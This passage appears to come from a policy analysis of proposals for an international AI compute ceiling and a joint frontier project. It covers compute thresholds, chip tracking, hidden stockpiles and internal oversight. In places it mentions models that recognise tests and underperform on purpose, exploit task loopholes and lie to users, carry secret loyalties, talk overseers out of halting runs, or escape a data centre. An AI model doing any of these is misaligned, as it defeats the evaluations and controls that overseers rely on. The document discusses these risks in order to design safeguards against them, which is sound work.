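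By the same calculation, two years of threefold gains make the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's 2025 draft about nine times looser, in terms of what a developer can build, than the 10²⁴ limit in the 2023 MAGIC proposal. Hausenloy and colleagues did expect MAGIC to lower its threshold over time.

Estimates of g vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses threefold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate, based on 231 language models, that the compute requirement halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.4. The estimates collected in *The Closing Window* (2026) range from 3 to 60.

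Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at sixfold. They first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests), into a single capability scale. Then they took three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Each family used one training recipe at several sizes, so any difference within it shows what extra compute buys when the method stays the same. They fitted

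C = k ln F + b,

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the method. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed C fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6. The weak point is k, which rests on twelve models. Taken one at a time, the three families give yearly gains anywhere between 1 and 50.

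| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | 10²⁴ cap after three years | Years until the cap reaches 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09× | Gains that do not depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 7.7 × 10²³ | about 50 |
| 1.8× | Slow end of the 2024 estimate | 1.7 × 10²³ | 7.8 |
| 3× | Common central figure | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.2 |
| 6× | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 |
| 60× | Top of the range in *The Closing Window* | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 |

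The first row comes from a dispute over how much progress depends on improvements that help mainly in very large runs, which matters more for a ceiling than the exact rate does. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two such improvements, the switch from an older network design to the transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. *Efficiency vs Capability* relays a similar breakdown for 2012 to 2023, in which scale-dependent changes account for 2,700× of a total gain of 6,930×. The remaining factor of about 2.6 would help a small run as much as a large one.

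If this pattern holds, developers who may not exceed 10²⁴ FLOP would gain far less each year than the headline rates imply, and officials could leave the cap unchanged for much longer. This is an inference, because no government has ever capped the field. It also relies on data that end in 2023, before reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) became common. DeepSeek-V3 suggests that methods for mid-sized training runs have kept improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists efficiency estimates at several scales among the data that economists still lack. Governments would want those estimates before signing an agreement.

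Progress can also come in jumps that an average rate doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If officials lowered the cap on a fixed schedule, another such jump would leave it too high. This is one reason MIRI's draft bans research into more efficient general-purpose training as well as large runs. Its technical body would also test the models that developers trained in the permitted band, to see what capabilities a given amount of compute was producing. The head of that body could lower a threshold immediately for thirty days, but the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change after that.

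A single project could be better than a regulator that only watches medium-sized runs at warning when the cap has to come down, because its researchers would often find efficient methods before outsiders did.

Keeping the cap fixed would still slow outsiders. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) splits the growth of frontier AI into three yearly factors: 1.5× from better chips, 2.5× from more spending and 3× from better algorithms, or 11.25× together. A fixed cap on the size of training runs cancels the gains from chips and spending, leaving only the algorithmic gains, which are about 45% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues reach a similar estimate, with frontier capability rising by 0.55 units a year and about 0.3 of that continuing if compute stood still. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on their scale, so outsiders under a fixed cap would need about three and a half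 years to make an equal advance.

The project's lead over law-abiding outsiders therefore shrinks unless officials keep lowering the cap. If the project's best model took 500 times the permitted compute, as Grok 4 did relative to 10²⁴, outsiders with the same methods would match it in 5.7 years if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, or in 3.5 years if it grew sixfold each year. Cheaper chips also let more people afford a training run at the limit. The verification paper puts the gain in compute per dollar at 1.3× a year, which, combined with threefold annual algorithmic progress, cuts the price of a given capability about sixtyfold in three years.

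### What a training cap does not count

Besides the later training and extra computation that Petropoulos and colleagues pointed to, Ansari describes two ways to get more out of a model without a large new training run: wrapping it in software that gives it tools and memory, and compressing a large model's abilities into a small one. In his illustration of the value of extra computation, a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that computes for longer before answering. At that ratio, a cap of 10²⁴ would limit outsiders to the level of a 10²⁶ model, well above GPT-4's compute, so the MAGIC and MIRI figures are less strict than they look.

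None of the EU, US and British thresholds that Ansari surveyed counts the computation used to run a model. MIRI's draft closes part of this gap by defining a training run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning, and by giving existing models their own limit of 10²³. But *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites cases in which a small, efficient addition of reinforcement learning brought large gains in reasoning. Reinforcement learning also needs less communication between machines than ordinary training does, so a group could more easily spread it across several sites. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan relies heavily on large training runs continuing to matter, and that the move towards longer reasoning may be an early sign that this is changing.

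Governments could also try to cap use. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting it. Some commercial technology is already running for fifteen of them, but he rated none as adequate against a capable state determined to cheat. Limits on use would also affect ordinary customers, whose queries someone would have to count. It is simpler to assume that outsiders will get as much as they can out of a permitted model and to set the training cap low enough to allow for that, although this makes the cap more expensive for lawful businesses.

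### Measuring "roughly human level"

The proposals offer several definitions that could serve as the project's own limit. Forethought defines AGI as a system that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, with a committee of experts to decide, if necessary, when that has happened. Forethought uses this definition only to time a change in the treaty. As a ceiling it would come far too late, since a model could outdo every living scientist and still not qualify because it cost more than a human plumber. MAGIC would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, the strongest available in 2023. Plan A would pause at the level of the best human experts, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by one of the plan's contributors, calls "top human geniuses".

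METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, developed a measure called the time horizon that could turn such phrases into a number. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A treaty could then require the project to stop at, for example, tasks that take a person a month. But the strongest models are now too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, and it regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

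Longer tasks would fix that, but they are slow and costly to prepare. If the project wanted 100 tasks of 160 working hours each and had three people attempt every one, the attempts would take 48,000 hours, or about 24 years of one person's work. The project would also have to keep the tasks secret so that no model learned the answers in training. A single project could at least spread the cost over its member governments. A joint regulator could use the same tests on several laboratories, but the tests would then have more chances to leak.

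The alternative is to combine many existing tests, as Ho, Denain and colleagues did. Their scale ranks models and benchmarks but has no human reference point, so "human level" has to be defined some other way. They found that their capability scores track METR's time horizons fairly closely (R² = 0.85), so one can be roughly converted into the other. Extending the trend three years ahead gave a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. A limit written in such units would have an error band whose upper end is more than ten times its lower end.

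A single score also hides uneven skills. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted and worse on one that involved identifying places from images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. If the ceiling were an average, a model that was dangerously good at hacking could pass because weak scores in other areas pulled its average down. The project would do better to list the abilities that matter, set a limit for each, and stop when a model reaches any one of them. Forethought's condition about automating AI research is a limit of this type. Plan A suggests another, in which researchers test how well models can hack or manipulate people and make sure that this falls short of what a model would need to escape from the data centre. That limit does not depend on any comparison with people, and it would automatically become stricter if the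 security turned out to be weak.

Test scores are best read as lower bounds on what a model can do. They depend on the wording of the instructions, the tools a model has and how long it may think, and a better technique can make an old model score much higher. MIRI's draft provides for tracking such techniques, and the project would have to retest models it had already approved.

A model might also recognise a test and underperform on purpose. Scher and colleagues point to current models that exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to stop them, so a low score is weak evidence of low ability. Training compute is a useful check because a model cannot disguise it. If the project used ten times the compute and found no gain on its tests, its staff should suspect that the tests were failing to measure the model's full ability.

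The project can also control the size of each step by limiting how much compute it adds. According to figures from Ho, Denain and colleagues, ten times the compute with the same methods adds about 0.39 units (0.168 × ln 10), more than a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Doubling it adds about 0.12, roughly a ninth. Doubling compute between tests would therefore risk a much smaller overshoot than a tenfold increase, though new methods could still cause unexpected jumps. In tests of their index on artificial data, the same group could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but the procedure also raised an alarm in 38% of cases where the pace had not changed. Three months at double the recent pace adds about 0.28 units, so the project would need to set its working limit at least that far below the level it feared.

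### When the limit may rise

Hausenloy and colleagues set no deadline for MAGIC, which would expand only once it had proved its existing models safe. Applied strictly, this rule might never allow the ceiling to rise, because nobody can yet prove much about how a large neural network will behave. They admit there is little evidence so far for the safer designs they have in mind.

Scher and colleagues also set no end date, and expect the halt to last perhaps decades. The conditions they suggest for lifting it include years of success in AI safety research, agreement among researchers that the field's methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls against misuse and the spread of the technology, and the creation of a globally monitored project that proceeds with caution. MAGIC would introduce the laboratory and the ban together, whereas MIRI's sequence starts with the ban and adds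 a laboratory only when it is time to go further. This spares governments the risk of a powerful institution while the ceiling is meant to hold.

They would wait so long because safety methods have to work on systems strong enough to take over, but researchers can only test them on weaker systems. They think researchers would have only one chance to find out whether the methods carried over. If they are right, passing every test below the ceiling would not justify raising it very far, and researchers would need to understand why their methods work. Someone who expects models to change gradually can accept raising the ceiling in small steps, with new tests at each one. A raised ceiling is also hard to lower, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training.

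Forethought's draft treaty is an interim arrangement that members must replace within five years of the expert committee declaring AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. The draft sets no ceiling, so only the rules for running the project would expire. A ceiling could have a similar end date, which would reassure governments that they were not giving up a technology permanently. It would also need a default if members missed the deadline, which the draft lacks. The safer default would leave the ceiling in place, because one that lapsed automatically would reward any member that stalled until the deadline.

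### How long a ceiling can wait

Astral Codex Ten's first reason for Plan A's aim to finish its work within a decade or two is that agreements decay. START and its successor New START, which limited US and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades between them, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted little more than two years. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, although North Korea left it and built a bomb. A ceiling between the United States and China would be more like the START treaties, because it would depend on two rivals each continuing to think the bargain worthwhile.

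The risk of hidden work is another reason for haste. Plan A assumes that each side might conceal 1.5% of its chips, and its forecasters think a covert project of that size would need more than a decade to set off a runaway acceleration of AI research. With access to the same methods, the project would reach the ceiling sooner, after about 3.8 years if gains were threefold each year or 2.3 years if they were sixfold. The longer estimate therefore depends on how much harder it is to push past the ceiling in secret than to reach it.

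The post also discusses dangers that stronger AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. These dangers grow with every year of delay, though nobody knows how to compare them with the risk from AI itself.

Ordinary technical progress sets the most definite deadline. Suppose governments want to prevent anyone from secretly training a system like Grok 4. If training efficiency improves threefold each year, the compute needed for a model of that class would fall from 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²² FLOP, which 16 chips could perform in a week, in about ten years. With sixfold yearly gains, this would take six years. A higher ceiling would last a little longer, since each extra factor of ten in compute adds about two years at the slower rate. Keeping a ceiling in place for several decades would require slowing the research itself. If a ban on efficiency research cut the yearly gain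 to 1.5-fold, the same fall would take about 27 years. Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about restricting research. They hope the restriction can stay narrow outside AI but accept that it would be fairly broad within it.

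## Ending frontier training outside the project

A compute threshold only constrains developers that governments can find and stop. To make one international laboratory the only place for frontier training, governments would have to locate the world's AI chips, halt training runs above the threshold, put inspectors in large data centres, track new chips from the factory, and decide what happens to the companies that do this training today. Scher and colleagues describe these steps in the most detail in their draft treaty. Hausenloy and colleagues cover them for MAGIC in a few paragraphs and do not cover the legislation that a moratorium would need.

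### Declaring the chips

The MIRI draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Its rules cover any group of chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents, whether in one place or joined by fast connections. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own it.

Governments would have 120 days to send a joint technical body a register of every such cluster. The register would list the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips, and how they are connected. Governments would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips, and the technical body would have to approve each move. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

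An appendix to the draft gives the order in which authorities should find clusters of different sizes. The last column of the table below extends the appendix's figures to a full year of training.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Target date for finding it | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Largest run in a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 2.8 hours | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
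| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | 5 × 10²³ |

The target dates for finding clusters roughly match the time a cluster of each size would need to break the draft's ban on new runs. A thousand chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, so authorities should have found every cluster of that size by day 10. They have two years to find the smallest clusters, although the treaty text says 120 days.

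Large data centres are easy to detect because they use so much power. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. The transmission lines that deliver this much power are visible to satellites, and the waste heat shows up in thermal images. A government might disguise a data centre as another heavy user of electricity, so Scher and colleagues would also send inspectors to aluminium smelters. They think intelligence services could probably find sites of about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

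To find the small clusters, authorities would need sales records from chip makers and server companies, interviews with the technicians who install cooling, and sting operations against black-market dealers. They could also buy chips from owners who came forward. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and, if necessary, asylum abroad.

Public information would not be enough to find all the data centres of any given size. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its public data on more than 500 AI supercomputers covers only 10–20% of what exists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that governments use their intelligence services to look for data centres and follow up with physical inspections.

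The MIRI draft treaty is weakest when one of its two leading members is suspected of a violation. A government that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But each inspection would need unanimous approval from the treaty's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own soil. The other would then have to rely on its own spies and satellites, which the draft encourages both to keep using.

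### Stopping the runs

MAGIC's members would require cloud-computing companies to block any training run above the threshold. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this would need no new domestic monitoring, because these companies already track the size of their customers' runs for billing and to enforce their terms of service.

This would work best for developers who rent all their chips from one provider. A customer could split its work among several providers, none of which would see the whole run, and a company that trains in its own data centre would be policing itself. Hausenloy and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough compute for a state-of-the-art model. With so few organisations, governments could also send orders to each one directly.

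The MIRI draft puts inspectors in the data centres, mainly to tell training from inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. With 2025 methods, chips that are training a model together have to exchange data much faster than chips that are only running one. Inspectors could therefore have the fast cables between machines replaced with slow ones, which would leave a chatbot working but make large training runs impractical. They could also rerun samples of the operator's declared work and compare the results. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

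Chips that report on their own use could eventually replace many of the inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect versions that resist tampering by a capable state to take two to five years to develop, plus time to install. Astral Codex Ten's estimate for the monitoring equipment in Plan A is one to two years. Until then, inspectors would have to work on site, as they do for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

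### Putting large stocks under inspection

Under the MIRI draft, a data centre with more than 10,000 chips could usually stay where it is and in private hands once inspectors had installed cameras and seals. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 chips would have to move them to a larger monitored site, but would still own the chips and could use them remotely, much as cloud customers do. The US government might have to pay for any chips it took, because the Fifth Amendment requires compensation for private property taken for public use.

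Moving chips together makes them easier to watch, and also easier to seize or bomb if a member breaks the agreement. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a government that expects to lose its chips has less reason to break it. But the host government could expel the inspectors and restore the fast cables, and a site with 100,000 chips would then pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. Destroying the chips would remove this danger, since a country starting again might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry. Scher and colleagues decided against it because people would lose the AI services they already use, and because they think inspection can work.

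*Mechanisms to Verify* also proposes concentrating chips in fewer countries. If fewer countries had enough hardware for a forbidden run, fewer governments would need to cooperate. The others would depend on the host countries for computing, which they might find hard to accept.

The MIRI draft would subject military and intelligence data centres to less intrusive checks, with more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Governments would probably insist on this, but it would also make it easier for a state to hide a covert project.

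### Controlling new chips

New chips could soon outnumber the ones inspectors had worked to find. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of an earlier scenario from the group behind Plan A, projects that the world's stock of chips will grow 2.25-fold a year. With that growth, factories would produce 125 new chips in a year for every 100 in use at the start. If new chips escaped control at the same low rate as old ones, the number of hidden chips would also grow 2.25-fold.

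Few companies make advanced AI chips, so tracking new chips is easier than finding existing ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and two or three firms make most of the specialised memory the chips need. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow chips from the factory until they were installed in a declared data centre, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making them. Members could normally sell each other chips, but selling chipmaking equipment would need the council's unanimous approval, because a country could otherwise join, build factories and then leave. Taiwan cannot easily sign a treaty alongside China, but it already lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States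 and the IAEA, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

Other proposals would also keep records of each chip. MAGIC's members would set up a "chip directory" and deny chips, designs and factory equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would give each advanced chip a unique number and have makers, sellers and resellers report every transfer until the chip is destroyed. Forethought's draft treaty relies on trade benefits for states "in good standing", which may persuade governments to join but would not reveal where their chips are.

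Controls on chip production become more effective over time because AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, so a hidden stock would age without new supplies. Governments could go further and limit how many chips anyone makes, which the MIRI draft allows. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A guessed that tight limits on chip supply could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, but showed no calculation.

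### What becomes of the companies, the weights and the staff

The proposals differ most on what would happen to existing AI companies. Under Plan A, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training models in monitored data centres. MIRI's draft would let companies keep selling access to their existing models but would end their frontier research. MAGIC, proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues, would take over frontier work and recruit researchers, but they do not say what the companies would get in return.

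Governments founding a single project could merge the laboratories into it, as Brundage would prefer. This would keep experienced teams together, but shareholders would want compensation and staff would keep all their old access. Governments could instead buy only the frontier teams and models and leave the companies their ordinary products, which would cost less but involve long arguments over how to separate the two. Hiring the companies as contractors could let the project start sooner, but they would still have a commercial interest in a higher ceiling. Closing the laboratories would be the easiest outcome to inspect, but it would put thousands of people with rare skills out of work, possibly within months.

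The weights of finished models are harder to control than chips. A company could hand over its strongest model and promise to delete its copies, but nobody could prove that none remained. MIRI's draft mostly avoids the problem by leaving existing models in use. A project with a ceiling below the best existing models could not do that. MAGIC would have started at about the level of GPT-4, so its members today would have to lock up many stronger models or accept their continued use. Controlling chips still gives some protection, because a thief needs hardware to run a stolen model at scale.

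Researchers keep their knowledge when they move. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 names on the published contributor lists of six model families. Allowing for companies that publish no such list, they estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. The people essential to building a frontier model probably number in the hundreds. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

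The draft would restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose models, training spread over many sites, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and faster or more efficient chips. A division of the technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place American and Chinese auditors in some organisations.

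The United States has a partial precedent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in private industry. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued a magazine to stop it from publishing how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A similar law for AI would cover far more people, many of whom now routinely publish their work.

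In the discussion of Plan A, a commenter argued that limits on data centres will fail if researchers can still publish, because someone will probably find a method efficient enough to run a dangerous system on modest hardware. A co-author of the plan replied that restricting what researchers may say to each other would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, though he was open to it if governments had the will and could limit the harm. Another reply pointed out that if American and Chinese officials supervised each other's research in secret, both governments would learn of any such method, and either could use it without the other knowing. Publication would spread the method more widely, but everyone would know it existed.

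Both sides in this dispute expect chip controls to stop being useful if methods improve enough, but they disagree about how likely that is. If most gains come from methods that help mainly in very large runs, as some of the evidence suggests, chip controls would work for longer and governments would have less need to restrict research.

### How much could stay hidden

Plan A's forecasters estimate that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, which reports the figure, most chips are in data centres that are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The post does not give the share each method would find, and no one has ever attempted such a search.

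What the missing 1.5% could do depends on the size of the world's stock of compute, for which there is no official count. The *Compute Forecast* projects 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, ten times the number in March 2025. On that path, the stock would be about 37 million in October 2026. A second estimate starts from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which put the number of H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025 at 660,000, or roughly a third of China's compute. That implies China had about 2 million. Abecassis and colleagues gave China's share of world compute as 15%, which makes the world total about 13 million. If that total also grew 2.25-fold a year, it would be about 25 million by October 2026. A round figure of 30 million falls between the two estimates.

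The hidden 1.5% of 30 million is 450,000 H100-equivalents. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, which is about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for each chip, one year of training would come to

450,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

That is about 28 times the compute used to train Grok 4 and 14 times the highest threshold in any of the proposals, Forethought's 10²⁷. The hidden chips would pass the 10²⁴ limit in under 40 minutes.

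This is the worst case, in which one owner holds all the hidden chips and uses them together. They would draw 315 megawatts, and satellite images would reveal a single site that large. If China had 15% of the stock, its hidden share would be 67,500 chips, which could complete a training run of 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, still above every proposed threshold. To avoid detection, a government would have to divide the chips among many smaller sites and would lose much of their combined computing power. But in less than a year, a single site of 1,000 chips could train a model with more compute than was used for GPT-4.

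A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in one year takes about 32,000 chips, roughly 0.1% of the stock, so a search would have to find 99.9% of the stock to rule it out. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year takes 32 chips, which no search could rule out. Under a limit as low as MAGIC's or MIRI's, governments could only make violations rare and risky.

A success rate of 98.5% looks optimistic because of smuggling, since the maker's records for a smuggled chip lead to the wrong customer. Epoch AI is 90% confident that between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips were smuggled into China, a range about three times as wide as the entire hidden stock in this example. However, Epoch AI made this estimate without China's cooperation, while a treaty would require China to declare the chips. Many smuggled chips may also be in large data centres, which inspectors could find without knowing who sold the hardware.

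Plan A estimates that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce a runaway acceleration of AI research that gave their owner an overwhelming military advantage. A covert project would have to run huge numbers of AI researchers and experiments as well as train a model, while competing with legal projects whose hardware kept growing. If the legal stock grew 2.25-fold a year, the hidden 1.5% would be only 0.3% of the total after two years. The estimate is plausible, provided that inspectors stop new chips from leaking out and the covert project cannot copy the best methods. But even if the agreement kept anyone from gaining an overwhelming advantage for ten years, it could still fail to hold the ceiling in the first year.

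### What a joint laboratory would change

Even with a joint laboratory, governments would have to account for every chip outside it. Suppose the project bought 3 million of the world's 30 million chips. Inspectors would have to find the other 27 million, and if they missed 1.5%, 405,000 would stay hidden. Chip makers, cloud companies and researchers around the world would face the same controls as under a ban with no laboratory.

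A single project could make the rules simpler to apply. If no one else were allowed to do large training runs, inspectors could require slow connections between machines at every large data centre outside the project, and any fast connection there would be a violation. This would come close to the clear danger signal in the 1946 plan. A joint regulator could get most of the same benefit by allowing exceptions at its few licensed sites. The signal would be weaker for reinforcement learning, which needs less communication between machines.

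The project could also employ people who lost their jobs because of the ban. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and other governments set up the International Science and Technology Center in 1994 to pay former Soviet nuclear scientists for peaceful research, so that they would not sell their skills to other states. An AI project could hire most of the 5,000 or so technical staff at the leading companies. Even hiring all of them at $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year, less than the $6.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues expect the leading training run to cost in 2028. The project could not hire the 70,000 people who go to the conferences, most of whom would still need permitted work elsewhere. Under a ban without a laboratory, governments could pay for safety research instead, but some frontier researchers would probably refuse to give up building models.

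Member governments might also have less reason to cheat if they could use the project's models, because they would gain little from secretly building similar ones. They could still gain a great deal from a model above the ceiling, so sharing the models would mainly discourage countries that only wanted to catch up.

The same sharing could help a covert project. The decade that Plan A's forecasters allow depends partly on cheats not having the best methods, but a multinational laboratory would teach those methods to scientists from every member country. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC's staff sign agreements not to do similar work after they leave. Such an agreement might stop a scientist from joining a company, but it would do little to stop a government from bringing its own citizens home to work in secret.

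## Checking that the project itself stays below the ceiling

Once governments have ended frontier training elsewhere, the project itself becomes the most likely place for someone to break the ceiling. It would have the largest lawful cluster of chips and employ many of the people who know how to use one. Its directors might decide that a bigger model was safe enough to train. A team might use more compute than it had declared. The host government might order either kind of violation, and might do so openly once it thought the other members could not prevent it.

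Outsiders would struggle to catch any of this. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that merging projects leaves fewer people with both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice. It also suggests that staff at a single project could more easily build a model with a secret loyalty, for example to one politician, without anyone noticing. Member governments would have to provide this scrutiny.

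### Who would notice

Each member could keep its own staff at every site. Forethought proposes nine founding members for its US-led project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Keeping one inspector from each on duty round the clock would take about 38 people per site working 40-hour weeks, before holidays and sickness. That is far fewer than the 300 that the 1946 consultants cited for a diffusion plant, but qualified people would be hard to find. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how the US government could safely run such a project if it took over all American work on AGI. It cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had never heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. It recommends recruiting overseers from independent groups such as METR, partly because the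 project may have absorbed most of the companies' own staff.

Inspectors would spend much of their time checking records of compute use. Suppose the project has 3 million H100-equivalents, the illustrative figure from the previous section. In a year they could perform about 9.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A 1% error in the records could hide 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to train Grok 4 almost twice. Inspectors would therefore need a log of every job as well as the totals, and would need to rerun samples to check that the logs were true, as Scher and colleagues propose for ordinary data centres.

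Staff would also have to report what their models can do. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends reports at regular intervals, whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list, and whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grows by a set factor. She notes that OpenAI's safety framework used a factor of two, Anthropic's four and Google DeepMind's six. A project working close to its limit should use the smallest factor, to keep any overshoot small. She also recommends setting the level that triggers a report well below the level that triggers a halt.

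Her model for emergencies is CRITIC, a US system for sending urgent intelligence to the President and other top officials. In its first year, it cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to under one hour. It automatically sends each message to all its recipients at once. An international project could alert every member government in the same way, so that no director or host official could delay the news.

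Outside evaluators with permanent access could run tests that the project's staff had never seen. Normally, either the evaluators must hand over their questions or the developer must hand over its model. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined avoided this. They put the model and a set of biology questions into a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer that neither side can look inside, and the evaluation then took less than two hours. The trial was a rehearsal using GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and both the model and the questions were already public. At the project, evaluators would also need proof that the model in the enclave was the one the staff were using.

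The people who build the models should not be in charge of these checks. Hastings-Woodhouse would set up an audit team to examine whether the safety methods work, and a separate team whose only job is to estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. She separates them because people who decide which risks are worth taking may let that judgement bias their estimates. In her plan, however, everyone ultimately answers to the US government. If that government ordered a breach of the ceiling, the teams would be reporting it to the people who had ordered it. An international project could avoid this by having inspectors report to their own governments as well as to the project's board.

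### Stopping a run from the inside

Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, a power she compares to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop it. The employee would alert a designated colleague, who would stop the run. Senior staff would take turns in this role and have no contact with the model during their turn, so that the model could not talk them out of acting. Within an hour the employee might have to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams. If those teams found the threat credible, the case would go to the board within several more hours for a final decision on whether to resume.

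A saboteur could also trigger a halt, so longer halts would need more senior approval. A project with a monopoly and a capability ceiling could tolerate many more false alarms than one racing a rival, which would lose ground with each of them. This is one of the clearer advantages of having no competitors.

The board would consist of civilian technical experts. The project's technical teams would have to present a safety case before training, after the main run, before internal use, and before giving a model new permissions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. The board could approve it only by a supermajority. US regulators already ask something similar of reactor designers, who must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet make a watertight case for very advanced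 models, and concludes that pauses are likely. A board that applied her rule strictly would create a ceiling even if the founders had never agreed on one.

The board's power to give orders would matter a great deal. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees US nuclear weapons plants, has a right of access and a right to an answer to its recommendations, but the Energy Department can reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants an act of Congress to give the board she proposes binding powers. An international project's board would have to get such powers from the founding treaty.

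If AI systems do the research, the project could move too fast for human overseers to keep up. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that if automated research made development 30 times faster, overseers might need to put in 30 times as many hours or more. A review team of 100 might then have to grow to 3,000. She recommends a hard limit on how much the project may use its own models to speed up its work, which would also make it harder for the project to cross the ceiling between inspections.

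### Off-switches for every founder

In its plan, Forethought assumes that the most dangerous insider is the host, the United States. Half the project's compute would be there and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to off-switches at the data centres. These measures are meant for a case in which the US government takes full control of the data centres after the project has built AGI.

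If a founder saw signs of this, its leader would trigger the switches, and the chips would stop before the host could finish another run. The plan leaves open whether one leader could do this alone. If so, the founders would almost certainly stop a real breach, but any one of them could also shut down the project through error, spite or a hacked control system.

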